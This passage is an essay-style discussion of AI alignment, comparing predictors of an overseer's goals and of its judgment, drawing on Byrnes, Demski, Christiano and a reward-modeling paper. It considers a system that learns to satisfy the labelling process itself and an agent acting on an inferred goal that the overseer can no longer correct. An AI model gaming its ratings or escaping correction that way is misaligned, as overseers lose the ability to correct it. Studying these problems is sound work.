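Byrnes's two difficulties with a learned stand-in for the overseer apply to both a predictor of goals and a predictor of judgment, but in different ways. One is that the stand-in may stop matching the real person, which can happen even if the person never changes, because the agent changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a reward model learns from ratings of a chatbot's early replies but then has to score different replies as training changes the chatbot. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model periodically, giving more weight to the old ratings most relevant to the chatbot's current replies. This improved results on summarizing and conversation. But reweighting only uses existing ratings, so if the cook has never rated anything like a lockout, the robot needs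 a new rating from her.

More ratings may not help if the predictor has learned to predict the rating process itself. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski imagines teaching a system what building a bridge means by showing it examples that people have labelled. The system might instead learn that building a bridge means producing whatever people labelled a bridge in its training data. This wrong idea fits the labels at least as well as the right one, and no extra example can rule it out, because nobody can label the same example both as a bridge and as not a bridge. Demski suggested asking people about made-up cases, including imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The cook could similarly say what she thinks of a lockout in a kitchen where no robot is collecting ratings. For this to work in general, the system would have to describe its ideas in terms people understand,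 which Demski considered a hard problem in itself.

The other difficulty Byrnes raises is that a judgment-based predictor can't evaluate a plan the overseer wouldn't understand, because it can predict only that the overseer would be confused. A goal-based predictor can still score the plan by forecasting its outcome and comparing that with what the overseer seems to want.

The agent would be more capable if it relied on the inferred goal in such cases, but the overseer's judgment could then no longer correct that goal. Christiano preferred to give up the plan, and hoped that overseers with AI help and more time would make such cases rare. If Byrnes is right to doubt Christiano's methods for building such overseers, developers will have a strong incentive to let the agent rely on the inferred goal, and Yudkowsky's objection will fully apply.
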